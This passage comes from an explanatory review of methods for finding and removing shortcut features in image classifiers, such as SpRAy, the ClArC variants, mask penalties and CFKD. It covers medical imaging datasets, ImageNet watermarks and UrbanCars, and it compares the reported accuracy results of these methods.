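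SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which used strips of plain blue at the border of photographs to recognise aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had created these strips when they padded the photographs to make them square by repeating the border pixels. They had missed the shortcut when they inspected the maps by hand.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended SpRAy to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet by ranking the classes on how cleanly their maps separate into groups. It also applied SpRAy to the network's inner layers. Among the laptop pictures, a group with nearly identical computer-drawn lids stood out most clearly at the input. The groups for swimming trunks separated best at an inner layer, where the two most distinct were ordinary pictures of trunks and only the third, which showed men's upper bodies, was a shortcut. A person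 therefore still has to decide which groups are shortcuts, and a low ranking did not guarantee that a class had none.

Anders and colleagues also tried a simpler method that looks for outliers in the activations. When they put a small grey patch on 25% of the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, the method did hardly better than chance at finding the marked images, because a marked aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane and its activations are not unusual for the class. The method found every marked image when they instead put the patch on images of other classes and labelled them as aeroplanes.

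### Turning marked images into a direction

Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from photographs but did not change the classifier. Anders and colleagues proposed Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a way to change the classifier, and tested it on other shortcuts.

The method starts with two sets of images from one class, one with the shortcut feature and one without, sorted using SpRAy's groups or by hand. The network processes both sets up to a chosen layer, and a linear classifier, in this case a support vector machine, learns to separate the resulting activations. The classifier's weight vector, scaled to length one, is the concept direction v.

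The projecting version, P-ClArC, inserts an extra step after the chosen layer, which replaces the activations x with

$$h(x) = (I - vv^{\top})x + vv^{\top}z,$$

where I is the identity matrix and z is the average activation of the images without the feature. The first term removes whatever x has along v, and the second puts back the amount that an average clean image has. Every image then has the same value along v, and nothing changes in the directions perpendicular to it. This leaves clean images intact only if they hardly differ from one another along v to begin with, so all the other features must lie in perpendicular directions. Anders and colleagues call this a strong assumption.

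The augmenting version, A-ClArC, adds the feature instead of removing it. It uses the same formula, but z is the average activation of the images *with* the feature. During further training, it applies this shift at random to images of every class, so the feature stops predicting the class. Training updates only the layers after the chosen one, because changing the earlier layers could change what v represents. For a simple watermark, one can paste the watermark onto the training images instead of using a direction.

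Both versions need a yes-or-no label for each image used to estimate the direction, but no outline of the feature. With P-ClArC, only the linear classifier needs training. A-ClArC needs training data and further training of the network, which lasted 10 epochs (passes through the data) in the ImageNet experiments. This further training gives the network a chance to learn to use other features. Anders and colleagues say P-ClArC suppresses a feature rather than unlearning it, and they don't expect it to improve how well the network generalises.

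P-ClArC stops information along v from reaching the later layers, whereas A-ClArC changes only the link between the feature and the label. Like DFR, A-ClArC leaves the feature as readable as before in the layers it does not retrain.

### The original experiments

Anders and colleagues first tested A-ClArC on handwritten digits. They coloured 20% of the training images of one digit. The trained networks were about 99% accurate on ordinary test images, but some were only about 10% accurate when every test image was coloured. After further training with the colour spread over all ten digits, every network was almost as accurate on coloured images as on ordinary ones.

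The results were more mixed on ImageNet with VGG-16, a convolutional network. Pasting a watermark of Chinese characters or a jigsaw pattern onto the training images made the network clearly more robust to that artifact. Pasting on a watermark from pictures of garbage trucks made little difference, apparently because the network had barely used it.

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on pictures of shawls, which are labeled "stole" in ImageNet. Many of these pictures show the shawl on a mannequin, and the network had learned to use the mannequin's head. They added the "mannequin head" direction to the activations of validation images from 100 classes. On a scale where each image's largest score is 1, the average score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, while the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. P-ClArC brought the scores back to 0.87 and 0.11.

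This recovery is weak evidence that P-ClArC removes mannequin heads. Projection removes anything along v, so it would undo most of a shift along v whatever v represents. Anders and colleagues recognise this problem and use attribution maps to check that the direction responds to the right part of the image.

The maps also allow a comparison, within one experiment, between shortcut features that stay in the same pixels and features that vary in position and appearance. P-ClArC removed the fixed features, the laptop lid and a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes, more precisely at layer 4. It removed the varying features, mannequin heads and men's upper bodies, more precisely at layer 10. So the varying features had to be removed at a deeper layer, but they were not simply harder to remove. The only evidence is maps for a few example images per feature, with no measure of how much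 of each feature remained.

A-ClArC failed on one of the varying features, a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas. Anders and colleagues suggest that the pattern varied too much between images or that their example images represented it poorly.

### Penalising the gradient

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, object that A-ClArC only indirectly discourages a network from using a feature. Their version, RR-ClArC, adds a penalty to the loss during further training:

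$$L_{RR}(x) = \left(\nabla_a \tilde{f}(a(x)) \cdot h\right)^2.$$

Here a(x) is the activation vector at the chosen layer, $\tilde f$ is the rest of the network, and h is the concept direction. The product of the gradient with h gives the change in the output when the activations move a small step along h. If the penalty reaches zero, a small step has no effect on the output, but a large step still might, because the later layers are not linear.

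RR-ClArC needs the same image labels as the other versions. Training VGG-16 with it took about 20% longer than ordinary further training. An older method that penalises gradients at the pixels took about 73% longer and needed a mask marking the shortcut feature in each image.

Masks are a problem for features that cover the whole image, such as a brightness change or a colour tint, because the mask covers the core features too. A concept direction needs only two sets of images, whose activations can differ consistently even if no particular pixel does. In a test on X-rays, the pixel penalty had no effect on a brightness shortcut, while RR-ClArC removed most of the shortcut's influence. A direction can also describe an object that appears in different places, as long as the layer responds to it in much the same way wherever it is.

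The next table gives accuracy in per cent for two shortcuts that appear in a specific part of the image. The first is a timestamp that Dreyer and colleagues inserted into training images of one ImageNet class and into every image of the biased test set. The second is the collar in CelebA photographs, where people wearing collars are less often blond and the network uses collars to predict hair colour. The biased test images for this shortcut are those that show a collar.

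| Network and correction | Timestamp, clean | Timestamp, biased | Collar, clean | Collar, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, none | 68.7 | 43.5 | 93.7 | 82.8 |
| VGG-16, P-ClArC | 68.3 | 62.6 | 56.6 | 60.8 |
| VGG-16, A-ClArC | 67.7 | 60.9 | 93.0 | 90.4 |
| VGG-16, RR-ClArC | 68.5 | 62.6 | 93.6 | 92.6 |
| ResNet-18, none | 66.7 | 52.9 | 96.8 | 58.3 |
| ResNet-18, P-ClArC | 67.0 | 61.7 | 96.5 | 64.4 |
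| ResNet-18, A-ClArC | 65.0 | 63.3 | 96.1 | 62.9 |
| ResNet-18, RR-ClArC | 66.5 | 64.0 | 95.8 | 75.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, none | 73.9 | 53.2 | 96.6 | 58.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, P-ClArC | 74.1 | 54.6 | 96.8 | 55.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC | 71.4 | 69.9 | 96.7 | 60.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, RR-ClArC | 73.9 | 70.8 | 92.0 | 77.6 |

RR-ClArC was the best or joint best on biased images in every case. With ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, all three corrections nearly always recovered a larger share of the lost accuracy for the timestamp than for the collar. This is consistent with more constant features being easier to remove, but the two shortcuts come from different datasets, and only the timestamp was inserted artificially.

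### An example with three axes

One direction may be enough to remove a constant feature but not a variable one. For example, suppose a fixed mark always shifts three of a layer's activations by (3, 0, 0). The concept direction is then (1, 0, 0), and projecting it out removes the whole shift.

Now suppose that a variable feature shifts the activations by (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) or (0, 0, 3), with equal probability. The average shift is (1, 1, 1), so the concept direction is

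$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(1, 1, 1).$$

When the shift is (3, 0, 0), the part along v is (1, 1, 1). Projection removes that part and leaves (2, −1, −1). The squared length falls from 9 to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so two thirds of it remains. The other two shifts give the same result. With k perpendicular axes instead of three, the share that remains is 1 − 1/k, or 90% for ten axes.

Projecting out all three axes removes the variable feature completely, but it may also remove core features. Suppose there is a fourth activation that the shortcut never affects, and a horse's body shifts the four activations by (0, 2, 0, 2). Projecting out all three axes removes half of the squared length of this shift. Projecting out only the average direction removes a sixth, and projecting out the fixed mark's direction removes none.

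The example assumes that the feature adds the same amount to the activations regardless of the rest of the image, that its versions lie along perpendicular axes, and that the estimated direction is exact. It also measures what remains by its squared length, which is not the same as its effect on the prediction. If the next layer only adds the three activations, the remainder contributes 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and the shortcut no longer affects the prediction. A later layer that treats the axes differently could still use the remainder. The gradient penalty is similarly limited because it makes the output insensitive to the average direction but not necessarily to each axis.

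In this example, it matters whether the feature shifts the *activations* consistently, which can differ from whether it looks the same in every image. A deep layer may respond similarly to many different mannequin heads, so that this variable feature behaves like the fixed mark. This would explain why Anders and colleagues had more success with mannequin heads at layer 10. Conversely, even an inserted mark can produce different shifts in different images, since Dreyer and colleagues found that a black timestamp on a dark background barely changes the activations. This may partly explain why P-ClArC recovered only 1.4 of the 20.7 points that EfficientNet-B0 lost because of the timestamp, though Dreyer and colleagues did not test that explanation.

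### A badly estimated direction

The direction that best separates two sets of activations can differ from the direction in which the feature shifts them. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) attributes the difference to "distractor" signals, which are unrelated to the feature but help a linear classifier separate the sets.

Suppose a tag raises the first of two activations by 1, and the lighting raises or lowers both activations by the same amount. The classifier can cancel the lighting by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). The tag's shift is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away. Projecting out the classifier's direction therefore leaves half of the shift's squared length.

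Dreyer and colleagues instead use the covariance between the activations and the labels t, which are 1 for images with the feature and 0 for the others:

$$h = \sum_{x,t} (a(x) - \bar a)(t - \bar t).$$

This is a multiple of the difference between the average activations of the two sets. In the lighting example, it gives the correct direction as long as the average lighting is the same in both sets.

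They tested the estimates by inserting a known feature into images and measuring how the activations changed. In VGG-16, the cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the average change was above 0.9 for the covariance method and below 0.6 for support vector machines and other standard classifiers. Projecting out a direction with cosine similarity s removes a share s² of the average change's squared length, so the covariance method would remove more than 81% of it and the other methods less than 36%.

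The attribution maps did not show this difference. For the timestamp, they highlighted the right part of the image for both good and poor directions. This weakens the check that Anders and colleagues used, especially because their directions came from a support vector machine.

### Damage to clean images

A correction can reduce accuracy even with a better estimate of the direction. All the corrections in the table used the covariance method, but P-ClArC still reduced VGG-16's accuracy on clean CelebA images from 93.7% to 56.6%. P-ClArC gives every image the same value along v, so if the network uses differences along v to recognise hair colour, it loses them even for people without collars. The same correction hardly affected clean accuracy with ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, which makes the damage hard to predict.

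*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) also reports that P-ClArC harms clean images, which it calls "collateral damage". It proposes applying the projection only under certain conditions instead of to every image, and finds that this does less harm. The correction then depends on choosing a condition that picks out the images that need it.

Recognizing some ImageNet classes, such as digital clocks and scoreboards, requires features like those of a timestamp, just as recognizing a meadow requires grass. Dreyer and colleagues inserted the timestamp into pictures of tench, a kind of fish, and found that A-ClArC and P-ClArC both reduced accuracy on such classes. The gradient penalty can apply to the output for a single class, and when they restricted it to "tench", the network kept its accuracy on clocks and scoreboards.

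### Shortcuts entangled with core features

Restricting the correction to one class does not help when the example images of a shortcut feature also share a core feature of that class. Anders and colleagues found this with pictures of stoles that had rounded corners. The corners were nearly identical across the pictures, but every picture also showed the same person in the same blue stole. P-ClArC removed the corners at layer 4, but at layer 10 it mainly reduced the network's use of the stole, and the corners became more important.

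Shirt collars caused a similar problem in a network that classified faces as male or female. The dataset had few women with collars, so Anders and colleagues estimated the direction from photographs of men alone. The direction also responded to uncovered ears, which often appeared with collars, and in one photograph to a woman's long hair. At layer 10, P-ClArC corrected 8.4% of the network's mistakes on men and 3.1% of those on women, but it also made 0.4% of the correct answers on men and 0.9% of those on women wrong. The network had been right about 94% of the time, so it lost more correct answers than it gained. Some loss is expected because collars also help predict the label in the test set.

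A more accurate formula for the direction cannot separate features that always occur together in the example images. Separating the blue stole from the rounded corners would require pictures of the same stole without rounded corners, or pictures of other stoles with rounded corners.

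## Artefacts in medical images: inserted marks and naturally occurring ones

Medical images often contain artefacts, which are things other than signs of the disease in question, such as a ruler next to a mole or a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. An artefact can become a shortcut feature if it appears more often with one diagnosis than with another. Naturally occurring artefacts come from ordinary clinical work and tend to vary in colour, size and position. Researchers also insert artificial ones, much like the marks in the CIFAR-10 images.

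### Coloured patches beside benign lesions

The ISIC archive is a public collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) downloaded 19,298 photographs of benign lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones from it for *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. An elliptical coloured patch, which they describe as a colour calibration chart, appeared in 46% of the benign photographs and none of the malignant ones.

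They took a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final classification layers on these photographs. They then ran two paired tests. In one, they removed the patches from benign test images with an inpainting network, which fills the gap with plausible skin. In the other, they copied patches onto 361 malignant test images, leaving out images where the patch would have covered part of the lesion. They also trained a second classifier on training images with the patches painted out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

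| Test images | Original training images | Patches painted out of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Benign, patch painted out | 78.8 | 99.3 |
| Benign, never had a patch | 53.7 | 58.6 |
| Malignant, no patch | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| Malignant, patch inserted | 19.1 | 51.2 |

The first classifier missed 11.4% of the malignant lesions without a patch and 80.9% of the same lesions with a patch inserted. Removing the patch from benign images that had one caused false alarms in 21.1% of them. A clinic that placed a colour chart beside every lesion and used this classifier could therefore miss most of its cancers, even though the classifier did well on the archive's own malignant images.

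Painting out the patches before training almost eliminated the false alarms, but inserting a patch still changed the second classifier's answer for 33.5% of the malignant images. This is surprising because that classifier had not trained on any skin photograph with an intact patch. Nauta and colleagues checked whether the inserted patches hid something important by painting skin over the same areas instead. That had little effect, so the patches themselves caused the errors. The researchers suggest that the patches were unlike anything in the new training data, which made the classifier's answers unreliable. Another possibility is that traces of the patches survived the painting. The masks used to locate the patches did not always cover them completely, so the researchers enlarged the masks before painting.

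The results for the patches suggest that removing a feature from the images and retraining may not solve the problem, although painting over the corner and retraining seemed to in the invented example of the stamped cows. Retraining without a feature removes the evidence that links it to a label, but does not train the network to ignore the feature if it appears later.

The table also shows that the benign images with and without patches differed in other ways. The first classifier correctly classified 99.9% of the benign lesions with a patch and 53.7% of those without, a gap of 46 points. Painting out the patches closed less than half of this gap. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may appear more often beside lesions that are clearly benign. The images with patches could also share another shortcut, such as a camera setting, that painting over the patch would not remove. This problem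 is general to natural artefacts, because whatever put the artefact in the image may also have changed other things.

### Finding and labelling artefacts with Reveal2Revise

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) extends Reveal2Revise, a workflow that consists of finding an artefact, building a representation of it, correcting the network, and retesting the network. The extension uses the network's activations to help label the affected images and outline the artefact, which reduces manual annotation.

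They use three image datasets and one dataset of heart recordings. In each, they inserted an artefact into some examples of a single class.

| Dataset | Examples | Inserted artefact | Share of the class | Natural artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, skin lesions | 25,331 | Black circle like the edge of a microscope's view | 20% of melanomas | Band-aids, rulers, skin markers, reflections |
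| HyperKvasir, images of the digestive tract | 10,662 | Timestamp | 10% of images with disease | Insertion tubes |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 28,878 | Increased brightness | 10% of enlarged hearts | Pacemakers |
| PTB-XL, heart recordings | 21,837 | Constant signal in the first second of one channel | 50% of one heart condition | Not studied |

The "band-aids" are probably the same objects as Nauta and colleagues' coloured patches, since both papers cite the same earlier study of them. For the images, Pahde and colleagues used a VGG-16, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, all pretrained on ImageNet. For the heart recordings, they used a one-dimensional ResNet.

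SpRAy, the method that grouped attribution maps of horse photographs, is used to search for artefacts, as are related methods that group neurons. One experiment, on a ResNet-50 trained on skin lesions, showed the effect of an artefact having a constant position. Grouping the attribution maps by their pixels put the images with black circles in a cluster but left the images with rulers scattered. When attributions from the third of the network's four blocks were grouped instead, the images with rulers formed a cluster too.

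A high co-occurrence rate can also make an artefact harder to notice. The constant signal inserted into half the recordings of one heart condition formed a coherent group that did not stand out as unusual, so a search for outliers could miss a very common shortcut. Pahde and colleagues found the signal with a different method, which describes each class by a few typical patterns of feature use. One pattern relied on the inserted signal and covered half of the test recordings.

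Once a few affected images are known, a linear classifier provides a concept direction h, as in the work on the copyright tag. Every other image x gets the score

$$s(x) = h^{\top} a(x),$$

where a(x) is its activation vector. A person inspects the images with the highest scores, corrects their labels and fits the direction again. This step uses a support vector machine. Although its direction is a poor estimate of how the artefact shifts the activations, it predicts well whether the artefact is present.

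Pahde and colleagues measured this ranking by average precision, which is 1 if every affected image ranks above every clean one. At the best layer for each artefact, it was 1.00 for band-aids and brightness, 0.96 for timestamps, 0.93 for rulers, 0.92 for the black circle and 0.87 for pacemakers. So natural artefacts were not consistently harder to label than inserted ones. Layer choice mattered more, at least for pacemakers, where average precision in VGG-16 ranged from 0.16 at an early layer to 0.87 at a later one. Some apparent errors for rulers and pacemakers were images that contained the artefact but lacked a label for it.

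To outline the artefact, they computed an attribution map for the score s(x) instead of for the diagnosis, and thresholded it to get a mask. They compared these masks with the true outlines by dividing the area that both cover by the area that at least one covers. The best result was 0.68 for timestamps but only 0.16 for the black circle, because the networks responded to the circle's edge and not to the whole black area.

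### Penalising attribution inside a mask

A mask makes it possible to tell a network which pixels it should not use. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), a method that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. If $m_k$ is 1 for pixels inside the artefact and 0 elsewhere, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{RRR}} = \sum_k \left(m_k \frac{\partial \log f(x)}{\partial x_k}\right)^2.$$

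Each derivative measures how much a small change to pixel k would change the prediction. Further training with this penalty should make the network less sensitive to the pixels inside the mask without preventing it from using the others. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) later replaced the derivative with a different measure of importance. They applied their method to the coloured patches in ISIC, and according to Nauta and colleagues it modestly improved performance.

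These methods need a mask for every affected image. If a timestamp always covers the same corner, one mask is enough for the whole dataset, but a ruler whose position varies needs a new outline in each image. Rieger and colleagues outlined the patches automatically by selecting regions whose colour differed from skin. That would probably work less well for an artefact close to skin colour.

An artefact that covers the whole image is a more basic problem. Suppose that the shortcut is brightness, and brightening an image adds a small amount ε to every pixel. The prediction then changes by about

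$$\varepsilon \sum_k \frac{\partial \log f(x)}{\partial x_k}.$$

To ignore brightness, the network only needs these derivatives to add up to zero. It can still respond to contrast, with positive derivatives at some pixels and negative ones at others. But a mask over the whole image penalises every derivative separately, including those the network needs to recognise the disease. RR-ClArC avoids this by penalising only the combined change.

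Dreyer and colleagues tested the mask penalty on another artefact with no visible outline, a text message hidden in the least significant bits of skin images. After correction, the attribution maps showed the network relying on arbitrary parts of the image. The penalty did reduce the attribution on timestamps and shirt collars.

Pahde and colleagues found that automatically generated masks can replace exact ones with little loss of accuracy in some networks. In VGG-16, accuracy on images with the black circle rose from 25% to 73% with exact masks and to 70–73% with automatic ones. The automatic masks covered mainly the circle's edge, which may be enough if the network uses only the edge. In ResNet-50, exact masks raised accuracy to 51% and automatic ones to 43% or 44%.

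### Which inserted artefacts were removed most fully

Pahde and colleagues tested corrected networks by inserting the artefact into test images of every class. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy without the artefact and then with it. The mask penalty uses exact masks and has no results for brightness, which has no outline. P-ClArC again projects out the concept direction.

| Network and correction | Black circle | Timestamp | Brightness |
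|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, none | 85 / 25 | 97 / 67 | 83 / 53 |
| VGG-16, mask penalty | 82 / 73 | 97 / 96 | – |
| VGG-16, RR-ClArC | 82 / 64 | 96 / 95 | 83 / 82 |
| VGG-16, P-ClArC | 42 / 58 | 78 / 88 | 77 / 78 |
| ResNet-50, none | 87 / 28 | 97 / 62 | 81 / 44 |
| ResNet-50, mask penalty | 84 / 51 | 97 / 82 | – |
| ResNet-50, RR-ClArC | 86 / 76 | 97 / 96 | 82 / 79 |
| ResNet-50, P-ClArC | 82 / 59 | 83 / 92 | 72 / 76 |
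| Vision transformer, none | 81 / 27 | 93 / 42 | 80 / 25 |
| Vision transformer, mask penalty | 77 / 59 | 92 / 54 | – |
| Vision transformer, RR-ClArC | 81 / 31 | 93 / 42 | 80 / 31 |
| Vision transformer, P-ClArC | 81 / 30 | 93 / 43 | 80 / 32 |

In the two convolutional networks, every correction recovered a smaller share of the lost accuracy for the black circle than for the other artefacts. For the circle, RR-ClArC recovered 65% in VGG-16 and 81% in ResNet-50, compared with 93% to 97% for the timestamp and brightness.

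The circle's form may not be the reason. It appeared in 20% of its class instead of 10%, and the skin dataset has eight classes while the others have two. It also covers part of the photograph, so even a network that ignored it might perform worse. ISIC already contains natural black circles, so the inserted ones were not an entirely new feature. All three artefacts have a fairly constant form, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of a constant appearance.

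The network's architecture made more difference than the artefact. RR-ClArC recovered 97% of the accuracy lost to the timestamp in ResNet-50 but none of it in the vision transformer, even though the transformer's measured sensitivity along the concept direction fell from 0.45 to zero. The transformer presumably still used the timestamp in a way that the estimated direction did not capture. Testing only that direction would therefore have wrongly suggested that the correction had worked.

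P-ClArC again reduced accuracy on clean images, most severely in VGG-16, where it fell from 85% to 42% on skin images. The reactive version, which applies the projection to only some images, kept this accuracy at 84% and did about as well as P-ClArC on images with the circle.

For the heart recordings, overall accuracy hardly changed, so the false positive rate for the affected condition is more informative. The inserted signal raised this rate to 43%. The mask penalty, with a mask over the first second, reduced the rate to 32%, RR-ClArC to 9% and P-ClArC to 2%. The signal had the highest co-occurrence rate of the four inserted artefacts, but P-ClArC removed nearly all the false positives with a single projection.

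Pahde and colleagues do not report how well correction worked for the natural artefacts. Measuring this in the same way would require inserting realistic rulers or pacemakers into test images, which they suggest their automatic outlines could help with. The nearest comparison is with Nauta and colleagues' patches, where retraining recovered 46% of the lost sensitivity to malignant lesions, less than RR-ClArC recovered for any inserted artefact in a convolutional network. But Nauta and colleagues used a different correction, trained only the final layers and counted only malignant lesions, so the lower figure is weak evidence that natural variation made the patches harder to remove.

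### Correction with eight conflicting images

The inserted artefacts appeared in at most half of a class, which left many clean images to learn from. Delzer and Bender tested correction methods under much harder conditions. For four of their five datasets, they used only 800 training and 200 validation images. The shortcut feature appeared in 2% of one class and in either 98% (symmetric versions) or 50% (asymmetric versions) of the other. The smallest groups therefore had eight training and two validation images.

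Two of the datasets are medical. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, and the shortcut is a pink or purple colour cast that depends on which hospital made the image. Follicles contains 1,507 images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The number of cell layers is the correct sign of growth, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so size is a natural shortcut. Delzer and Bender used this dataset with its original proportions. The other datasets are artificial squares with a light or dark background, and CelebA portraits in which the shortcut is the opacity of a watermark or the person's gender.

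The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each dataset and applied DFR, GroupDRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC or counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). CFKD uses an image generator to alter each image just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher, in practice a human expert, then decides whether the correct label has also changed. For example, if the generator changed only the colour cast, the label stays the same, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training set as a new conflicting image. The experiments did not include mask penalties.

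The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and attribute. Methods that need group labels used the true ones. The last row is the mean of the rows above.

| Dataset | None | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | GroupDRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
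| Watermark, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Watermark, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Gender, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Gender, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
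| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases and RR-ClArC was second best overall, so the explanation-based methods generally did better than DFR and GroupDRO. But most of the difference comes from the non-medical datasets. Over the three medical cases, the five methods' averages range only from 75.9% to 79.3%.

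The comparison also favours CFKD because its teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, which gave CFKD information the other methods lacked. A human expert could provide similar information, but would have to inspect thousands of generated images. Bender helped develop CFKD, so an independent replication would be useful.

DFR was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender gave it no separate images for refitting the last layer. On most datasets it had to reuse eight training images per group. The network already classified nearly all of these correctly, so the loss was close to zero and there was little left to learn from them. On Follicles, DFR had 93 images per group and raised average accuracy by ten points.

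CFKD and RR-ClArC both failed on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17. CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while GroupDRO raised it to 75.6%. On the symmetric version, which has the same colour cast, RR-ClArC did best and raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 68.7%. The distribution of the colour cast over the classes may explain the reversal, since its appearance did not change, but chance may also have played a part. With two validation images in a group, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points.

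CFKD has an advantage at very high co-occurrence rates because it can create conflicting images when the training set has none. Delzer and Bender cite earlier experiments in which it reduced a shortcut that agreed perfectly with the label. The other four methods need additional images in that situation.

All the methods except CFKD also depend on group labels, which real medical datasets seldom include. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy. This worked almost perfectly for the squares, but they could not get usable labels for either version of the gender dataset, one version of the watermark dataset, or the symmetric version of Camelyon17. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, rather than by the colour cast. The watermark was difficult even though it was always in the same corner, perhaps because every image had one and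 only its opacity varied.

Correcting a network with poor labels can make it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. On Follicles, between 63% and 97% of the labels in each group were correct. With these labels, RR-ClArC's average accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. P-ClArC's rose slightly, from 76.6% to 78.3%, although it relies on the same kind of concept direction.

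## Watermarks and co-occurring objects: ImageNet-W and UrbanCars

The medical experiments mostly corrected one artefact at a time, but ordinary photographs can contain several shortcut features. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied how reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut affects its reliance on the others. They used a watermark that occurs naturally in ImageNet and a dataset they built with two shortcuts in each picture.

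### The watermark in the carton class

Many training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or someone to contact there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one, and a ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of images over all 1,000 classes. Anders and colleagues had already made a VGG-16 more robust to a watermark of Chinese characters, and Li and colleagues then measured how widely networks depend on one.

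Attribution maps don't show this shortcut clearly, because the watermark lies on top of the carton. Li and colleagues therefore built a paired test, ImageNet-W, by writing the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times in half-transparent white across the middle of every validation image. The *IN-W Gap* is the accuracy on these images minus the accuracy on the originals. The *Carton Gap* is the same difference for carton images alone, and a positive value means the watermark helps the network recognise cartons.

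With the watermark, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Averaged over the models in the main comparison, overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points and carton accuracy rose by 26.7. Even CLIP, which learns from captioned web images and was not trained on ImageNet's labels, gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in one of the datasets used to train CLIP.

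The IN-W Gap measures more than the shortcut. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, but the average probability it assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so much of the loss probably came from the watermark obscuring the picture. The Carton Gap is more specific to the shortcut, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so each carton image changes it by two points.

Li and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 with other watermarks in the same position.

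| Watermark | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| English, the letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.8 | +4 |

"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" concludes that the presence of a watermark matters, not its content. But the effect on the carton class was much larger for dense East Asian characters, which look more like the watermarks in the training set. The network seems to have learned a family of similar marks, so a correction for one watermark might miss others. The watermark texts also differ in length and stroke density, which may explain part of the difference.

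Deleting the watermarked carton images would require labels that ImageNet lacks. It could also leave the class with fewer pictures from China, since many of these images come from Chinese shopping sites. Li and colleagues instead added random watermarks to training images of every class, varying the characters, size and position, and retrained only the last layer. This narrowed the IN-W Gap from −25.4 to −5.8 and the Carton Gap from +30 to +14, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

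### Two shortcuts in one picture

UrbanCars gives much more control. Each image has a car in the centre, a street or country scene behind it, and another object on the right, such as a stop sign or a cow. The classifier has to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images. The object also matches it in 95%, independently of the background. Both shortcuts therefore match the car in about 7,220 of the 8,000 training images, while only the background conflicts in about 380, only the object in another 380, and both in about 20.

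Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect images where both shortcuts conflict with the label, so Li and colleagues report three gaps. Each gap is the accuracy on one kind of conflicting image minus the accuracy on a test set weighted like the training data. The background gap uses images where only the background conflicts with the label, the object gap uses images where only the co-occurring object does, and the joint gap uses images where both do.

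In the table, "subsampling" means discarding images until every labelled group is the same size, then training the whole network on the remaining images. DFR refits only the last layer on the same kind of subsample. The second column lists the shortcut labels each method used in training.

| Method | Labels | Weighted accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
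| GroupDRO | Both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| GroupDRO | Background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO | Object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| DFR | Both | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
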